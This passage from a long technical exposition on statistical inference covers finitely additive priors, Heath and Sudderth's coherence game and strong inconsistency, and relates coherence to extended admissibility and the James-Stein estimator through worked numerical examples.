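Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show that such sequences do not connect the two descriptions, although they look like versions of the same idea and some statisticians have tried to connect them this way. An improper limit gives the relative weights inside the range, while a finitely additive limit describes how probability accumulates at its edges.

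Suppose a success probability θ has a beta prior, with density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1). As a and b shrink to zero, the relative weights of values between 0 and 1 approach 1/(θ(1 − θ)), whatever the ratio of a to b. Nearly all the probability moves next to 0 and 1, but the ratio determines how it is split. If a = b, half ends up at each end, while if a = 3b, a quarter ends up next to 0 and three quarters next to 1. These two priors have different finitely additive limits, but after 7 successes in 10 patients they lead to the same limiting posterior, with density proportional to θ⁶(1 − θ)².

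Their main theorem shows that we can alter any sequence of ordinary priors whose probability leaves every bounded set so that it approaches any improper prior we like, without changing its finitely additive limits. For example, when the numbers from 0 to 10,000 are equally probable, those up to 100 have about 1% of the probability. We can change their relative weights by redistributing that 1% among them in a chosen pattern. If we do the same with the numbers up to √n when the numbers from 0 to n are equally probable, the redistributed share shrinks to zero as n grows. The finitely additive limits therefore stay the same, but the improper limit follows the chosen pattern.

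We can do the same for the balance by making the uniform priors rise like e^θ near zero, over a range that widens slowly enough that its share of the probability tends to zero. The finitely additive limits do not change, but the posterior for a reading of 10 now approaches a normal distribution centred on 11 instead of 10. Someone who justifies the confidence measure by a finitely additive uniform prior therefore needs a further reason to centre the posterior on 10 rather than 11.

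Some finitely additive priors have no posterior. *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors* (Heath and Sudderth, 1989) gives an example with a countably additive sampling model. The coin and the printing machine are another example. Let θ = 0 stand for heads, and after tails let θ be the printed number. The printed number then has an ordinary distribution given each value of θ. A posterior must assign a distribution for θ to every possible observation, and averaging these distributions over the observations must recover the prior. But the posterior probability of θ = 0 must be 1 for every printed number, so its average is also 1. The prior probability was 1/2, so no posterior exists.

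These priors matter for confidence because Heath and Sudderth's condition for a coherent rule, unlike static coherence, leads to them.

### Confidence curves that never reach 1

Sometimes exact coverage does not produce a full probability distribution. Suppose the balance shows 6 grams for one object and 2 grams for another, with independent errors of standard deviation 1, and ρ is the ratio of the first true weight to the second. If X₁ and X₂ are the readings, ρX₂ − X₁ is normal with mean zero and variance 1 + ρ². Dividing by its standard deviation gives a pivot, and the observed readings give the curve

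C(ρ) = Φ((2ρ − 6)/√(1 + ρ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below z. The curve's percentage points give these upper limits, a method due to Edgar Fieller:

| Level | Upper limit for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 95% | 17 |
| 97.5% | 150 |
| 99% | none |

As ρ grows, the fraction inside Φ approaches 2, so the curve approaches 0.977 and never reaches 1. The remaining 0.023 is the one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the second object weighs nothing. If its weight could be almost zero, the ratio could be very large.

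A better procedure would not remove the problem, because Koschat (1987), in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution*, proved that no procedure with a given confidence level for the ratio of two normal means gives bounded intervals with probability 1. Within a large class of sensible procedures, only Fieller's has exact coverage.

One response is to leave the 0.023 unassigned. Bickel calls the result an *incomplete probability measure* and notes that G. N. Wilkinson built a theory of incoherence on such measures in 1977. An agent who bet with this measure would sell a one-dollar ticket on "the ratio is some finite number" for 97.7 cents and be certain to lose 2.3 cents, provided the second object weighs something. Bickel's definition of a significance function excludes this curve because it does not rise from 0 to 1.

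Another response is to place the missing probability "at infinity", beyond every finite bound. The total is then 1, but the probability that the ratio exceeds b never falls below 0.023, however large b is. A finitely additive distribution on finite ratios can have this property, but a countably additive one cannot. This reading follows from the definition of finite additivity, and Bickel does not propose it. Under it, no finite set of bets can guarantee the agent a loss, but it is a poor basis for decisions. Whatever ratio the agent announces, the expected squared error is infinite, because the error exceeds any bound with probability at least 0.023.

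### Does finite additivity conflict with avoiding a Dutch book?

De Finetti defended the uniform distribution on the whole numbers and also held that a rational agent must avoid a Dutch book. *Beyond finite additivity* argues that these two positions clearly conflict. In a lottery with one ticket for each whole number, the uniform distribution gives every ticket probability zero of winning the one-dollar prize. The agent should be happy to sell the first ticket for 25 cents, the next for 12.5 cents, the next for 6.25 cents, and so on, since each sale looks better than fair. But the sales bring in only 50 cents altogether, and the agent is certain to owe a dollar on one of the tickets.

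De Finetti's definition avoids this result by considering only finite sets of bets. The restriction has a reason. An agent who finds each of two bets acceptable should accept both together, and repeating this argument covers any finite number of bets, but not infinitely many. Assuming that infinitely many acceptable bets are acceptable together is already close to assuming countable additivity, so the lottery will not persuade anyone who rejects that assumption.

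De Finetti had a second definition of coherence, in which the agent announces forecasts instead of prices. The forecasts are coherent if no rival set has a total squared error that is smaller by at least a fixed amount in every case. De Finetti proved that the two definitions agree when there are finitely many prices or forecasts, and Schervish and colleagues extended the result to many other ways of scoring forecasts. In *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) examine how the definitions differ when there are infinitely many.

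The lottery is an example of such a difference. An agent who forecasts zero for every ticket always has a total squared error of 1, from the winning ticket. Suppose a rival forecasts q₀, q₁, q₂, …, whose squares add up to S. If ticket w wins, the rival's error is 1 − 2q_w + S. If S is finite, q_w approaches zero along the list, so the rival does worse than the agent for all but finitely many winning tickets. If S is infinite, the rival always does worse. So no rival forecasts beat the agent's in every case, even though the agent's opinions lead to a sure loss across infinitely many bets.

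Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish made a different objection in 1983, which does not need infinitely many bets. They argued that nobody can hold all three of these claims:

- The Dutch book argument sets the standard for coherent belief.
- Probabilities that are only finitely additive are coherent.
- An agent's preferences need not include any prize that is worth the same whatever happens.

A single bet shows the difficulty. Let ω be a positive whole number with the uniform distribution, and suppose a token will be worth 1/ω dollars. The token is worth less than a cent unless ω is at most 100, which has probability zero. The same reasoning applies to every smaller amount, so the agent values the token at nothing and gives it away, losing something of value whatever ω is. This is not a Dutch book in dollars, because de Finetti's definition requires a loss of at least some fixed positive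 amount and 1/ω can be arbitrarily small. But if the loss is measured in tokens, it is always exactly one.

A defender of finite additivity can reject the third claim and insist on a unit whose value does not depend on the facts in question. This is reasonable in a statistical decision where the loss function already measures every outcome in such a unit. It is harder to defend if the Dutch book argument is meant to derive probabilities from preferences alone, because the agent must then already have a way to recognise the constant unit. An ordinary confidence measure is countably additive, so neither this objection nor the infinite lottery affects it, but both matter to anyone who justifies the measure by a finitely additive prior.

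## When is the whole rule from data to odds coherent?

No opponent can make a Dutch book against a confidence measure for one observed data set, but the same is true of an agent who ignores the data. David Heath and William Sudderth's stricter test applies to all possible data sets together. Some confidence measures pass it, including Student's t, but a measure with exact coverage can still fail.

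### Heath and Sudderth's game

Heath and Sudderth (1976), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, describe a game with three participants:

1. A master of ceremonies chooses a parameter value θ and draws data x from the sampling model for that θ.
2. The master of ceremonies shows x to a bookmaker and a gambler.
3. The bookmaker posts odds on sets of parameter values.
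4. The gambler places finitely many bets, for or against any of these sets.
5. The master of ceremonies reveals θ, and the other two settle up.

Suppose the bookmaker gives a set A the probability q(A | x), and the gambler buys b(x) one-dollar tickets on it (a negative number means selling). The gambler may choose a different set and a different number of tickets for each x, but the number must stay within a fixed bound. The gambler wins

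b(x) × (1[θ in A] − q(A | x)),

where 1[θ in A] is 1 if A contains θ and 0 if not. Averaging over the data with θ held fixed gives the expected winnings at θ. The bookmaker's rule is incoherent if some finite combination of bets has expected winnings of at least ε at every θ, for some fixed ε above zero.

In de Finetti's Dutch book, the gambler wins against the agent in every case. Here the gambler may lose on some samples, as long as the average gain over samples is positive. Eaton and Freedman, in *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors*, report that some observers see this as a small variation on de Finetti's idea and others as a major, even subversive, change. Someone who thinks that only the observed data matter can reject this test. A frequentist has less reason to reject it, because a coverage rate is also an average over data that nobody observed.

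Heath and Sudderth give an example of an incoherent rule. An observation x is uniform between θ/2 and 3θ/2, where θ is positive, and the bookmaker uses a flat prior. The posterior density is then proportional to 1/θ between 2x/3 and 2x, so "θ is at most x" has probability (log 3 − log 2)/log 3, or about 0.369. But x is at least θ in half of all samples, whatever θ is. A gambler who always pays 36.9 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if θ is at most x therefore gains 13.1 cents on average. The confidence measure avoids this loss. Because this is a scale model, the matching prior is proportional to 1/θ, which gives "θ is at most x" a probability of exactly 1/2.

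### Coherent odds are posteriors of finitely additive priors

Heath and Sudderth proved that a rule assigning a probability distribution for θ to every x is coherent if and only if it is the posterior of some finitely additive prior. A rule is the posterior of a prior if two ways of averaging any bounded function of θ and x give the same result. The first averages over x for each θ, then over θ using the prior. The second averages over θ for each x using the rule's probabilities, then over x using the overall distribution of the data.

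Such a posterior is coherent. For any x, the average of 1[θ in A] under the posted probabilities is q(A | x), so every bet has average winnings of zero. Averaging in the other order must also give zero, so the prior average of the expected winnings at θ is zero. The expected winnings therefore cannot be at least some ε > 0 at every θ, because their prior average would then be at least ε. This last step requires only finite additivity.

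For the converse, suppose first that θ has only two possible values. Each betting scheme has two expected winnings, one for each value, which we can plot as a point in the plane. The gambler can combine schemes, rescale them and reverse them, so the points fill the whole plane, a line through the origin or just the origin. If the rule is coherent, no point has two positive coordinates. This excludes the whole plane, and it means that a line must slope downward or lie along an axis. We can then draw an arrow perpendicular to the line with no negative coordinate and rescale its two coordinates to add up to 1. These coordinates are the prior. Because the arrow is perpendicular to the line, every scheme has expected winnings that average zero under this prior, which makes the odds its posterior. (If the only point is the origin, any prior will do.)

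With infinitely many parameter values, the points become bounded functions of θ, and a theorem about separating convex sets provides the perpendicular. The theorem guarantees a finitely additive prior but not a countably additive one. In 1969, David Freedman and Roger Purves had already proved a version for finite sets of parameter values and data, where the two kinds of additivity are equivalent.

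The theorem alone doesn't establish which familiar rules are coherent. For each rule, we have to find a suitable prior and check that it has a posterior, because some finitely additive priors don't have one.

### Shifts and changes of scale

For the balance, a suitable prior is the finitely additive uniform distribution that we get as the limit of uniform distributions between −n and n as n grows. Suppose the reading is x = θ + e, where e is the error. For a fixed e, x runs from −n + e to n + e as θ runs from −n to n. These ranges differ only by a length |e| at each end, which is a negligible share of the whole when n is large. We therefore get the same limit whether we spread θ evenly and set x = θ + e or spread x evenly and set θ = x − e.

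The data therefore have the same uniform distribution as the parameter, and the posterior for θ is the distribution of x − e, which is the confidence measure. The argument works for any error with a countably additive distribution, so it applies to every location model with a single reading.

Deriving Student's t as a posterior requires a prior for two unknowns, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. If every observation is multiplied by a positive number and then shifted by a constant, the sample mean and standard deviation change in the same way as μ and σ. Heath and Sudderth use a finitely additive prior that is unchanged by these operations and find that the posterior for μ is the usual t distribution. For the laboratory's nine weight differences, this is the distribution of 1.2 + 0.5T. The rule that produced it is therefore coherent over all possible data sets.

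Both cases depend on a prior that stays the same under a group of operations. A group is *amenable* if it has a finitely additive probability of this kind. Roughly, this requires sets so large that any given operation moves only a negligible share of their members out of the set. For shifts, the range from −n to n works when n is large. *Amenability* (Bondar and Milnes, 1981) includes shifts, changes of scale and combinations of the two among the amenable groups. The group of all invertible matrices of a given size, two-by-two or larger, is not amenable.

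Student's t is coherent even though Buehler and Feddersen found a relevant subset for it, because their gambler's average gain shrinks toward zero as the true mean moves away from zero. If the mean is five standard deviations from zero, fewer than one sample in 10,000 qualifies for a bet, and a gambler buying one-dollar tickets gains an average of less than a hundredth of a cent per sample.

Higher stakes wouldn't change this, because the game puts a fixed bound on them. The gambler could add subsets centred on numbers other than zero, but finitely many of them always leave some possible means far from every centre. The theorem also rules out every other finite scheme.

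### Exact coverage is not enough

Suppose two independent observations are uniform between θ − ½ and θ + ½. A statistician can build an exact confidence measure from the mean of the two alone. The mean lies within h of θ with probability 1 − (1 − 2h)², so the 50% interval is the mean plus or minus 0.146.

The gambler also looks at the range R, the distance between the two observations. Both observations are within half a unit of θ, so θ is within (1 − R)/2 of their mean. If R is above 0.707, θ is within 0.146 of the mean and the interval certainly contains it. The range exceeds r with probability (1 − r)², so this happens with probability 0.086 for every θ. A gambler who buys a ticket for 50 cents only in these samples gains 50 cents each time, or 4.3 cents per sample on average. The rule is therefore incoherent even though its coverage is exact.

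The gambler can do better by using every value of the range:

| Range | Possible values of θ | Coverage of mean ± 0.146 | 50% interval given the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | mean ± 0.40 | 37% | mean ± 0.200 |
| 0.5 | mean ± 0.25 | 59% | mean ± 0.125 |
| 0.8 | mean ± 0.10 | 100% | mean ± 0.050 |

Buying tickets when the range is above 0.414 and selling them when it is below brings in about 17 cents per sample.

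The remedy is to condition on the range R, whose distribution does not depend on θ. Given R, the mean is uniform within (1 − R)/2 of θ, so the conditional confidence measure is uniform over the possible values of θ. Its 50% interval is the middle half of these values, shown in the last column. This interval covers θ 50% of the time for every range, and therefore overall. The measure equals the flat-prior posterior from both observations and is coherent. But its 50% interval has an average length of 0.333, compared with 0.293 for the interval based only on the mean, so a statistician who wanted the shortest average length at exact coverage would prefer the incoherent rule.

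Part of the fault in this example is static, because the measure based on the mean gives some probability to values that the data rule out. Bickel's exclusion of pathological intervals might apply here. A rule can also fail without that fault. Suppose we weigh an object twice on the balance, whose readings have a standard deviation of 1 gram, and the bookmaker uses only the first reading, x₁, to form a normal distribution centred on x₁ with standard deviation 1. This distribution gives exact coverage and allows no Dutch book for any pair of readings.

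The ticket "θ is above x₁" always costs 50 cents. The gambler buys it if the second reading is higher than the first, and buys "θ is below x₁" if the second is lower. The lower of two readings is more likely than a randomly chosen reading to be an underestimate, so the gambler's ticket wins in three samples out of four. The gambler gains 25 cents on average at every θ.

In Bickel's game with posted odds, a statistician could ignore some of the data without penalty because the client ignored the data too. Heath and Sudderth's gambler can exploit a statistician who does this. *Consistency and strong inconsistency of group-invariant predictive inferences* (Eaton and Sudderth, 1999) gives a general result for rules that respect the symmetries of the model, so that adding 3 grams to every observation, for instance, shifts the odds by 3 grams. Under some technical assumptions, at most one such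 rule is coherent, apart from unimportant differences. The only candidate uses the distribution of a pivot, conditional on the features of the sample that the symmetries leave unchanged, such as the range in the uniform example. If the group of symmetries is amenable, this rule is coherent, and under mild further conditions it is the posterior from the right Haar prior.

For the laboratory's weight differences, the coherent rule is the t distribution based on all nine. The t distribution based on only the first five also has exact coverage, but someone who sets odds by it can be made to lose a fixed amount on average, whatever the true mean and standard deviation.

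The theorem applies to predictions too. The difference between two readings of the balance has variance 2, so if the first reading is x, the next will be within a gram of it with probability 0.52, whatever the weight. A common shortcut is to estimate the parameter and then treat the estimate as the truth. Here, the shortcut predicts that the next reading will be normal, centred on x with standard deviation 1, which gives the same event a probability of 0.68. A gambler who sells tickets on this event to someone using the shortcut gains about 16 cents each on average. Bickel's predictive distribution has variance 2 and gives the correct 0.52.

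### Coherent odds without exact coverage

The Behrens–Fisher problem asks how far apart two normal means are when the two standard deviations are unknown and may differ. Fisher's approach gives each mean its own t distribution and treats the two as independent. If the sample means are m₁ and m₂ with standard errors s₁ and s₂, the difference between the true means has the distribution of

m₁ − m₂ + s₁T₁ − s₂T₂,

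where T₁ and T₂ are independent and follow Student's t with the appropriate degrees of freedom. Heath and Sudderth obtain the same distribution as the posterior from an invariant prior. The operations are separate shifts and changes of scale for the two samples, which form an amenable group, so the rule is coherent.

Its coverage is not exact. With two observations in each sample, we can calculate the coverage rate directly. T₁ and T₂ then have one degree of freedom, and s₁T₁ − s₂T₂ has the same distribution as (s₁ + s₂)T₁. Each standard error is half the distance between the two observations in its sample. The 50% interval is therefore m₁ − m₂ plus or minus half the sum of the two distances. If α is the angle whose tangent is the ratio of the true standard deviations, the coverage rate of this interval is

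(2/π) × [arcsin(cos α/√2) + arcsin(sin α/√2)].

The coverage rate is 66.7% when the standard deviations are equal and 61.2% when one is three times the other. It approaches 50% as their ratio becomes extreme. For the 95% interval, it is 99.6% when the standard deviations are equal.

Robinson (1976), in *Properties of Student's t and of the Behrens-Fisher Solution*, reports that Behrens-Fisher intervals always cover the true value more often than their stated level. A gambler who always bought tickets on the 50% interval would gain an average of 16.7 cents if the standard deviations were equal. The average gain is positive at every ratio of the standard deviations, but it falls toward zero as the ratio becomes very large or very small, so it doesn't make the rule incoherent.

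Rules therefore rank differently in the two betting games. In Bickel's game, the Behrens–Fisher rule has a positive risk, while the rule that uses only the mean of two uniform observations has none. In Heath and Sudderth's game, the Behrens–Fisher rule is coherent and the mean-only rule is not. A user who wants both exact coverage and coherence has to check them separately.

### Strong inconsistency

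In 1976 the statistician Mervyn Stone described improper priors that lead to a more visible conflict, called *strong inconsistency*. Some event involving the data and the parameter has a posterior probability that exceeds its sampling probability by at least a fixed margin, for all data and all parameter values. The general definition replaces the event's probability with the average of a bounded quantity.

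Eaton and Freedman prove that a rule is strongly inconsistent exactly when a gambler can beat it in the sense of Heath and Sudderth. If the posterior probability of an event is always too high, the gambler can win by selling tickets on it. Conversely, if a gambler has a winning scheme, the expected winnings are always zero under the bookmaker's odds but at least some ε > 0 under the sampling model. This difference makes the rule strongly inconsistent.

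Stone's best-known example uses a four-sided die whose faces show a, b and their opposites, A and B. Someone throws it an unknown number of times and writes down the results, deleting any neighbouring pair of opposites. The remaining string is θ. One more throw, recorded under the same rule, changes θ into the string x. The statistician sees x and wants to infer θ.

Whatever θ is, the last throw shortens the string with probability at most 1/4, because only one face is the opposite of the final symbol. If θ is empty, the probability is zero. Suppose the statistician uses a flat prior over all strings. If x is not empty, θ is either x without its last symbol or x with one of three symbols added. The flat prior makes these four strings equally probable, and in three of them the last throw shortened the string. The posterior probability of shortening is therefore 3/4, or 1 if x is empty. A gambler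 who always sells tickets on "the last throw shortened the string" gains at least 50 cents on average.

The flat prior fails because it strongly favours long strings. There are three times as many strings of length 11 as of length 10, and about two thirds of all strings of up to n symbols have exactly n. The edge of a large set of strings is never a negligible part of the set, so the group of operations on these strings is not amenable. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, also study a simplified model that keeps only the string's length. A flat prior on the length removes the strong inconsistency and gives shortening a probability of 1/4 for any x longer than zero.

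Ordinary statistical models can have the same problem. Eaton and Freedman consider normal observations with several coordinates, mean zero and an unknown covariance matrix, which describes the variances and correlations. Many Bayesians predict the next observation with the Jeffreys prior, which does not change under any invertible linear transformation. Suppose we have two observations with two coordinates each, and the gambler bets that the square of the next observation's first coordinate will be less than the sum of the squares of the first coordinates already observed. By Eaton and Freedman's formulas, the prediction gives this event a probability of 0.5, but its sampling probability is 0.707 for every covariance matrix. The gambler therefore gains an average of 20.7 cents on each ticket that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the event happens.

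Eaton (2008), in *Dutch book in simple multivariate normal prediction*, derives a coherent prediction from a smaller, amenable group, the triangular matrices. Eaton and Sudderth call it troubling that this prediction depends on the order in which the statistician lists the coordinates.

A rule can be incoherent even when the group is amenable. For the balance, the prior density e^θ centres the posterior on x + 1 instead of x. This posterior gives the event "θ exceeds x" a probability of 0.84 for every reading x, but the event occurs in only half of all samples. The gambler sells, for 84 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if θ exceeds x, and gains 34 cents on average whatever the object weighs.

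### Can ordinary priors approximate an inconsistent rule?

Statisticians often defend an improper prior as the limit of proper priors. For the density e^θ, we could restrict θ to the range from −n to n and rescale the density to have total probability 1. For any *fixed* reading x, the posterior then approaches the normal distribution centred on x + 1 as n grows. The limit is incoherent even though every restricted prior is proper and therefore coherent.

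The approximation is good only for readings that the restricted prior makes improbable. About 63% of the prior's probability lies within a gram of its upper end, n, so most readings are also close to n. The posterior for such a reading stops at n, but the normal distribution continues past it. As n grows, any fixed reading becomes less typical.

In October 2026, Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié proved that this happens with every strongly inconsistent rule. They compare two posteriors by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. They average this distance over the data that the proper prior predicts. If a rule is strongly inconsistent, the average stays above a fixed positive number for every proper prior.

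The proof compares three probabilities for the inconsistent event. Suppose its sampling probability is at most α for every θ, and its probability under the inconsistent rule is at least β for all data, where β > α.

1. Averaging the sampling probabilities over a proper prior gives at most α.
2. Averaging that prior's own posterior probabilities over the data it predicts gives the same number, so this is at most α too.
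3. Averaging the inconsistent rule's probabilities over the same data gives at least β.

The probabilities of this event under the two posteriors therefore differ by at least β − α on average, so the average total variation distance between the posteriors is also at least β − α. The posterior from any proper prior is, on average, at least 0.34 away from the rule centred on x + 1. For Stone's flat prior on strings, the bound is 0.5.

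Berger and colleagues proposed in 2009 that an improper prior is permissible only if proper priors approximate its posterior on average, under a stricter measure of distance. They suggested from examples that this condition would exclude strong inconsistency, and this follows from the theorem.

It also gives the missing reason to centre the posterior on 10 instead of 11 when the balance shows 10 grams. Proper priors can approximate either answer for that one reading, but only the rule that centres the posterior on the reading x is the average limit of posteriors from proper priors. With a uniform prior from −n to n, the approximation fails only for readings near the ends, and their share of all readings shrinks to zero as n grows.

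### How much can a coherent rule get wrong?

A bookmaker who is certain that the object weighs 500 grams, whatever the reading, is coherent. The gambler gains nothing if the weight is 500 grams, so the expected winnings are not positive for every possible weight. This bookmaker is a Bayesian whose prior puts all its probability on 500 grams. Coherence also permits odds that no reasonable prior would explain.

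Suppose the bookmaker uses the usual confidence measure for readings below 0 and above 1,000 grams. For every reading in between, the bookmaker posts a normal distribution centred on 500 grams with standard deviation 1. After a reading of 10 grams, the bookmaker is then almost certain that the object weighs between 497 and 503. This rule is also coherent, and the theorem gives a short proof:

1. The usual confidence measure is the posterior of an invariant, finitely additive prior, under which the data have the same distribution as the parameter.
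2. This distribution gives every bounded region probability zero, so a reading between 0 and 1,000 grams has probability zero.
3. If we change the odds for those readings, the average of any bounded quantity changes by at most a fixed number times zero. The new odds are therefore also a posterior of the same prior, and they are coherent.

If the object weighs 10 grams, the gambler can win almost a dollar on nearly every sample. But readings between 0 and 1,000 grams are extremely rare when the true weight is far outside that range, so the expected winnings have no positive lower bound.

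The proof holds however wide the range is, so the range could include every reading that a real balance will ever show. Therefore, if the model allows θ to be any number, coherence doesn't restrict the odds for data that anyone will actually observe. The region doesn't even have to be bounded. Berti and Rigo (1994), in *Coherent Inferences and Improper Priors*, study finitely additive priors that give probability zero to every set whose mass under the improper prior is finite. With a flat prior, these sets include any collection of intervals of finite total length, and the same proof applies to them.

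Errors can also extend over half the line. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié use the prior density 1 + e^θ, which is almost flat for very negative values and close to e^θ for large positive ones. The event "θ exceeds x" always has sampling probability 0.5, but its posterior probability is 0.504 at a reading of −5, 0.71 at 0 and 0.84 at 5. A gambler who sells a ticket on this event at its posterior probability has positive expected winnings at every θ, but they fall toward zero as θ becomes more negative. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié call this *weak inconsistency*. They show that suitable proper priors approximate the rule on average, so it is not strongly inconsistent and is therefore coherent.

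The same weakness makes the confidence measure for Lindley's waiting times coherent in Heath and Sudderth's game, although no single ordinary or improper prior can reproduce it. Cornfield argued that such odds must lead to certain loss, and Bickel's reply covered only one data set. When θ is close to zero, the waiting time multiplied by θ has almost the same distribution whatever θ is, so the model is almost a scale model. A finitely additive prior can be uniform in log θ and give probability one to the values of θ below any positive number, however small. Under this prior, the difference between the waiting-time model and a true scale model has no effect on any average, and the confidence measure is a posterior. This answers Cornfield, but the prior gives probability zero to every range of θ that is bounded away from zero.

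The condition is much stricter when the parameter has a limited range. *Coherent and Continuous Inference* (Lane and Sudderth, 1983) considers models and rules that change continuously. It proves that if the parameter space is compact, such as the range from 0 to 1,000 grams with both endpoints included, every coherent rule of this kind is the posterior of a proper, countably additive prior. The normal confidence measure then fails the condition because it gives a tiny probability to impossible weights. A gambler who sells tickets on those weights has positive expected winnings at every θ, with a positive minimum. For an object of 500 grams, the expected gain from one-dollar tickets is less than 10^−27,000 dollars. The condition thus rules out a rule with a negligible fault here, yet on the whole line it allows near certainty that an object weighs about 500 grams after a reading of 10.

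*Fully Coherent Inference* (Brunk, 1991) studies a stronger condition, which requires that if a gambler's expected winnings are never negative, they must be zero almost everywhere under the prior. This would exclude the rule derived from the prior 1 + e^θ, which gives the gambler an advantage at every parameter value. But it would also exclude Student's t with two observations, because Buehler and Feddersen's gambler has positive expected winnings at every mean and standard deviation.

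## How does this differ from doing well over repeated sampling?

Coherence is a property of odds, but frequentists more often judge a decision rule by its risk, the average loss over repeated samples. If the rule is to report a balance's reading x as the weight, the risk equals the expected posterior loss. However, the two averages can also rank rules in opposite orders.

Suppose a statistician uses the prior density e^θ, which centres the posterior on x + 1. Under this posterior, the expected squared error is 1 for announcing x + 1 and 2 for announcing x. Over repeated samples these values are reversed at every weight, with risk 1 for x and 2 for x + 1. The statistician cannot discover this by calculating expected posterior loss, because the calculation uses the same distribution that led to x + 1.

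Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves that with a proper prior, choosing the action with the lowest expected posterior loss for each data set also minimises the repeated-sampling risk averaged over the prior. That average is a sum over data sets, so we can minimise each term separately. Most of the confidence measures discussed here have no proper prior, so decisions based on them need another argument.

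### Comparing rules by their risk

Here are the risks of four rules for a balance with a standard deviation of 1 gram and squared-error loss:

| Rule | 8 grams | 10 grams | 12 grams | 20 grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Announce x + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Announce the midpoint of x and 8 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 36.25 |
| Announce x, but add or subtract 1 on a coin toss if x is between 9 and 11 | 1.16 | 1.68 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

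A rule is *admissible* if no other rule has a risk that is never higher and is lower at one or more parameter values. It is *minimax* if its largest risk is as small as possible. It is *extended admissible* if no other rule has a risk that is lower by at least some fixed positive amount at every parameter value.

Announcing x meets all three conditions. The midpoint rule is admissible but not minimax, because its risk grows without limit. Announcing x + 1 meets none of the three conditions, and for any a, the risk of announcing x + a is a² higher than that of announcing x at every parameter value.

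The coin-toss rule is inadmissible because announcing x has a lower risk at every weight. But the gap is below 10^−18 at 20 grams and shrinks toward zero at larger weights. No other rule beats the coin-toss rule by a fixed amount at every weight, because no rule can keep its risk below 1 by a fixed amount at all large weights. The coin-toss rule is therefore extended admissible.

### From coherent odds to extended admissible decisions

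A rule is *Bayes* for a prior if no other rule has a lower average risk under that prior. Heath and Sudderth proved that every Bayes rule for a finitely additive prior is extended admissible. The converse holds if the loss is bounded and the set of available rules is convex, meaning that a decision maker may also choose between rules at random.

The first half has a short proof. If another rule's risk were lower by at least some ε > 0 at every parameter value, its average risk under the prior would also be lower by at least ε, so the original rule would not be Bayes.

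The converse uses the same kind of separation argument as the theorem about coherent odds:

1. Take an extended admissible rule and subtract its risk from the risk of each rival. Each difference is a bounded function of θ.
2. Choosing between two rivals by lot gives a risk that is a weighted average of theirs, so the differences form a convex set.
3. Because the rule is extended admissible, no difference is below a fixed negative number at every θ.
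4. A separation theorem then provides a finitely additive prior under which every difference has an average of zero or more. No rival has a lower average risk, so the rule is Bayes for this prior.

This gives a frequentist a reason to care about coherence. If a confidence measure is the posterior of a finitely additive prior and the loss is bounded, minimising expected posterior loss gives a Bayes rule, which is extended admissible. In the laboratory's decision about recalibrating its new balance, the largest loss is 19 and Student's t is coherent, so the one-sided t-test at level 0.05 is extended admissible, meaning that no other rule lowers the expected loss over repeated sampling by a fixed amount at every mean and standard deviation.

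Incoherent odds can lead to a decision rule that has higher expected loss than another rule at every parameter value. In Heath and Sudderth's example, x is uniform between θ/2 and 3θ/2, and the loss from announcing *a* is |θ − *a*|/*a*, capped at 3. The flat prior leads to announcing 4x/3, while the confidence measure for this model leads to announcing 2x/√3. The expected loss is 0.284 for the first rule and 0.268 for the second, whatever the value of θ.

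But extended admissibility is a weak guarantee. The bookmaker whose odds centre on 500 grams for every reading between 0 and 1,000, and on the reading itself otherwise, is coherent. Announcing the centre of these odds is extended admissible for the same reason. Yet if the object weighs 10 grams, this rule has a risk of about 240,100, compared with 1 for announcing the reading.

The guarantee also depends on the parameter's range. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, prove that if the parameter space is compact and the risks are continuous, the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for ordinary priors. If the weight must lie between 0 and 1,000 grams, announcing x is no longer extended admissible, though the best rival's guaranteed advantage is only about 0.00004. For unbounded losses, Duanmu and Roy use priors that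 allow infinitely small probabilities and show that, among rules with finite risk, the extended admissible ones are those whose average risk under some such prior is within an infinitely small amount of the minimum.

Some problems have no extended admissible rule. For example, if someone must pay a positive fee but may choose its size, half of any proposed fee is always better. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, solve this by also letting the decision maker randomise with finitely additive probabilities. The decision maker could then pick a positive fee at random so that it is below any given positive amount with probability 1 and its average is zero. With such randomisation and finitely additive priors, every problem whose loss is bounded below has a minimax rule, and every admissible rule is Bayes.

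### Ten estimates at once

The difference between admissibility and extended admissibility matters when the laboratory estimates several quantities together. Suppose it compares ten pairs of balances. Each true difference θᵢ has an estimate xᵢ, with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1 gram, and the loss is the sum of the ten squared errors. We write θ and x for the two lists of ten numbers, and |x|² for the sum of the squares of the xᵢ.

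For k estimates, the confidence measure is N(x, I), the product of k independent normal distributions with means xᵢ and standard deviation 1. The laboratory minimises expected loss under this measure by announcing x, which has risk k at every θ. Heath and Sudderth use their theorem to prove that this rule is extended admissible. Its risk is constant, so any rule with a smaller maximum risk would beat it by a fixed amount at every θ. Extended admissibility rules this out, so the rule is also minimax.

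Charles Stein proved in 1956 that announcing x is nevertheless inadmissible when k is 3 or more. The *James–Stein estimator*, named after Willard James and Stein, has a lower risk at every θ. It announces

(1 − (k − 2)/|x|²) x,

which usually pulls all the estimates toward zero, and pulls harder when |x|² is small. To find its risk, we expand the squared error:

k − 2(k − 2) E[Σ(xᵢ − θᵢ)xᵢ/|x|²] + (k − 2)² E[1/|x|²].

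Integration by parts with the normal density shows that the first average in brackets equals (k − 2) E[1/|x|²]. The risk is therefore

k − (k − 2)² E[1/|x|²].

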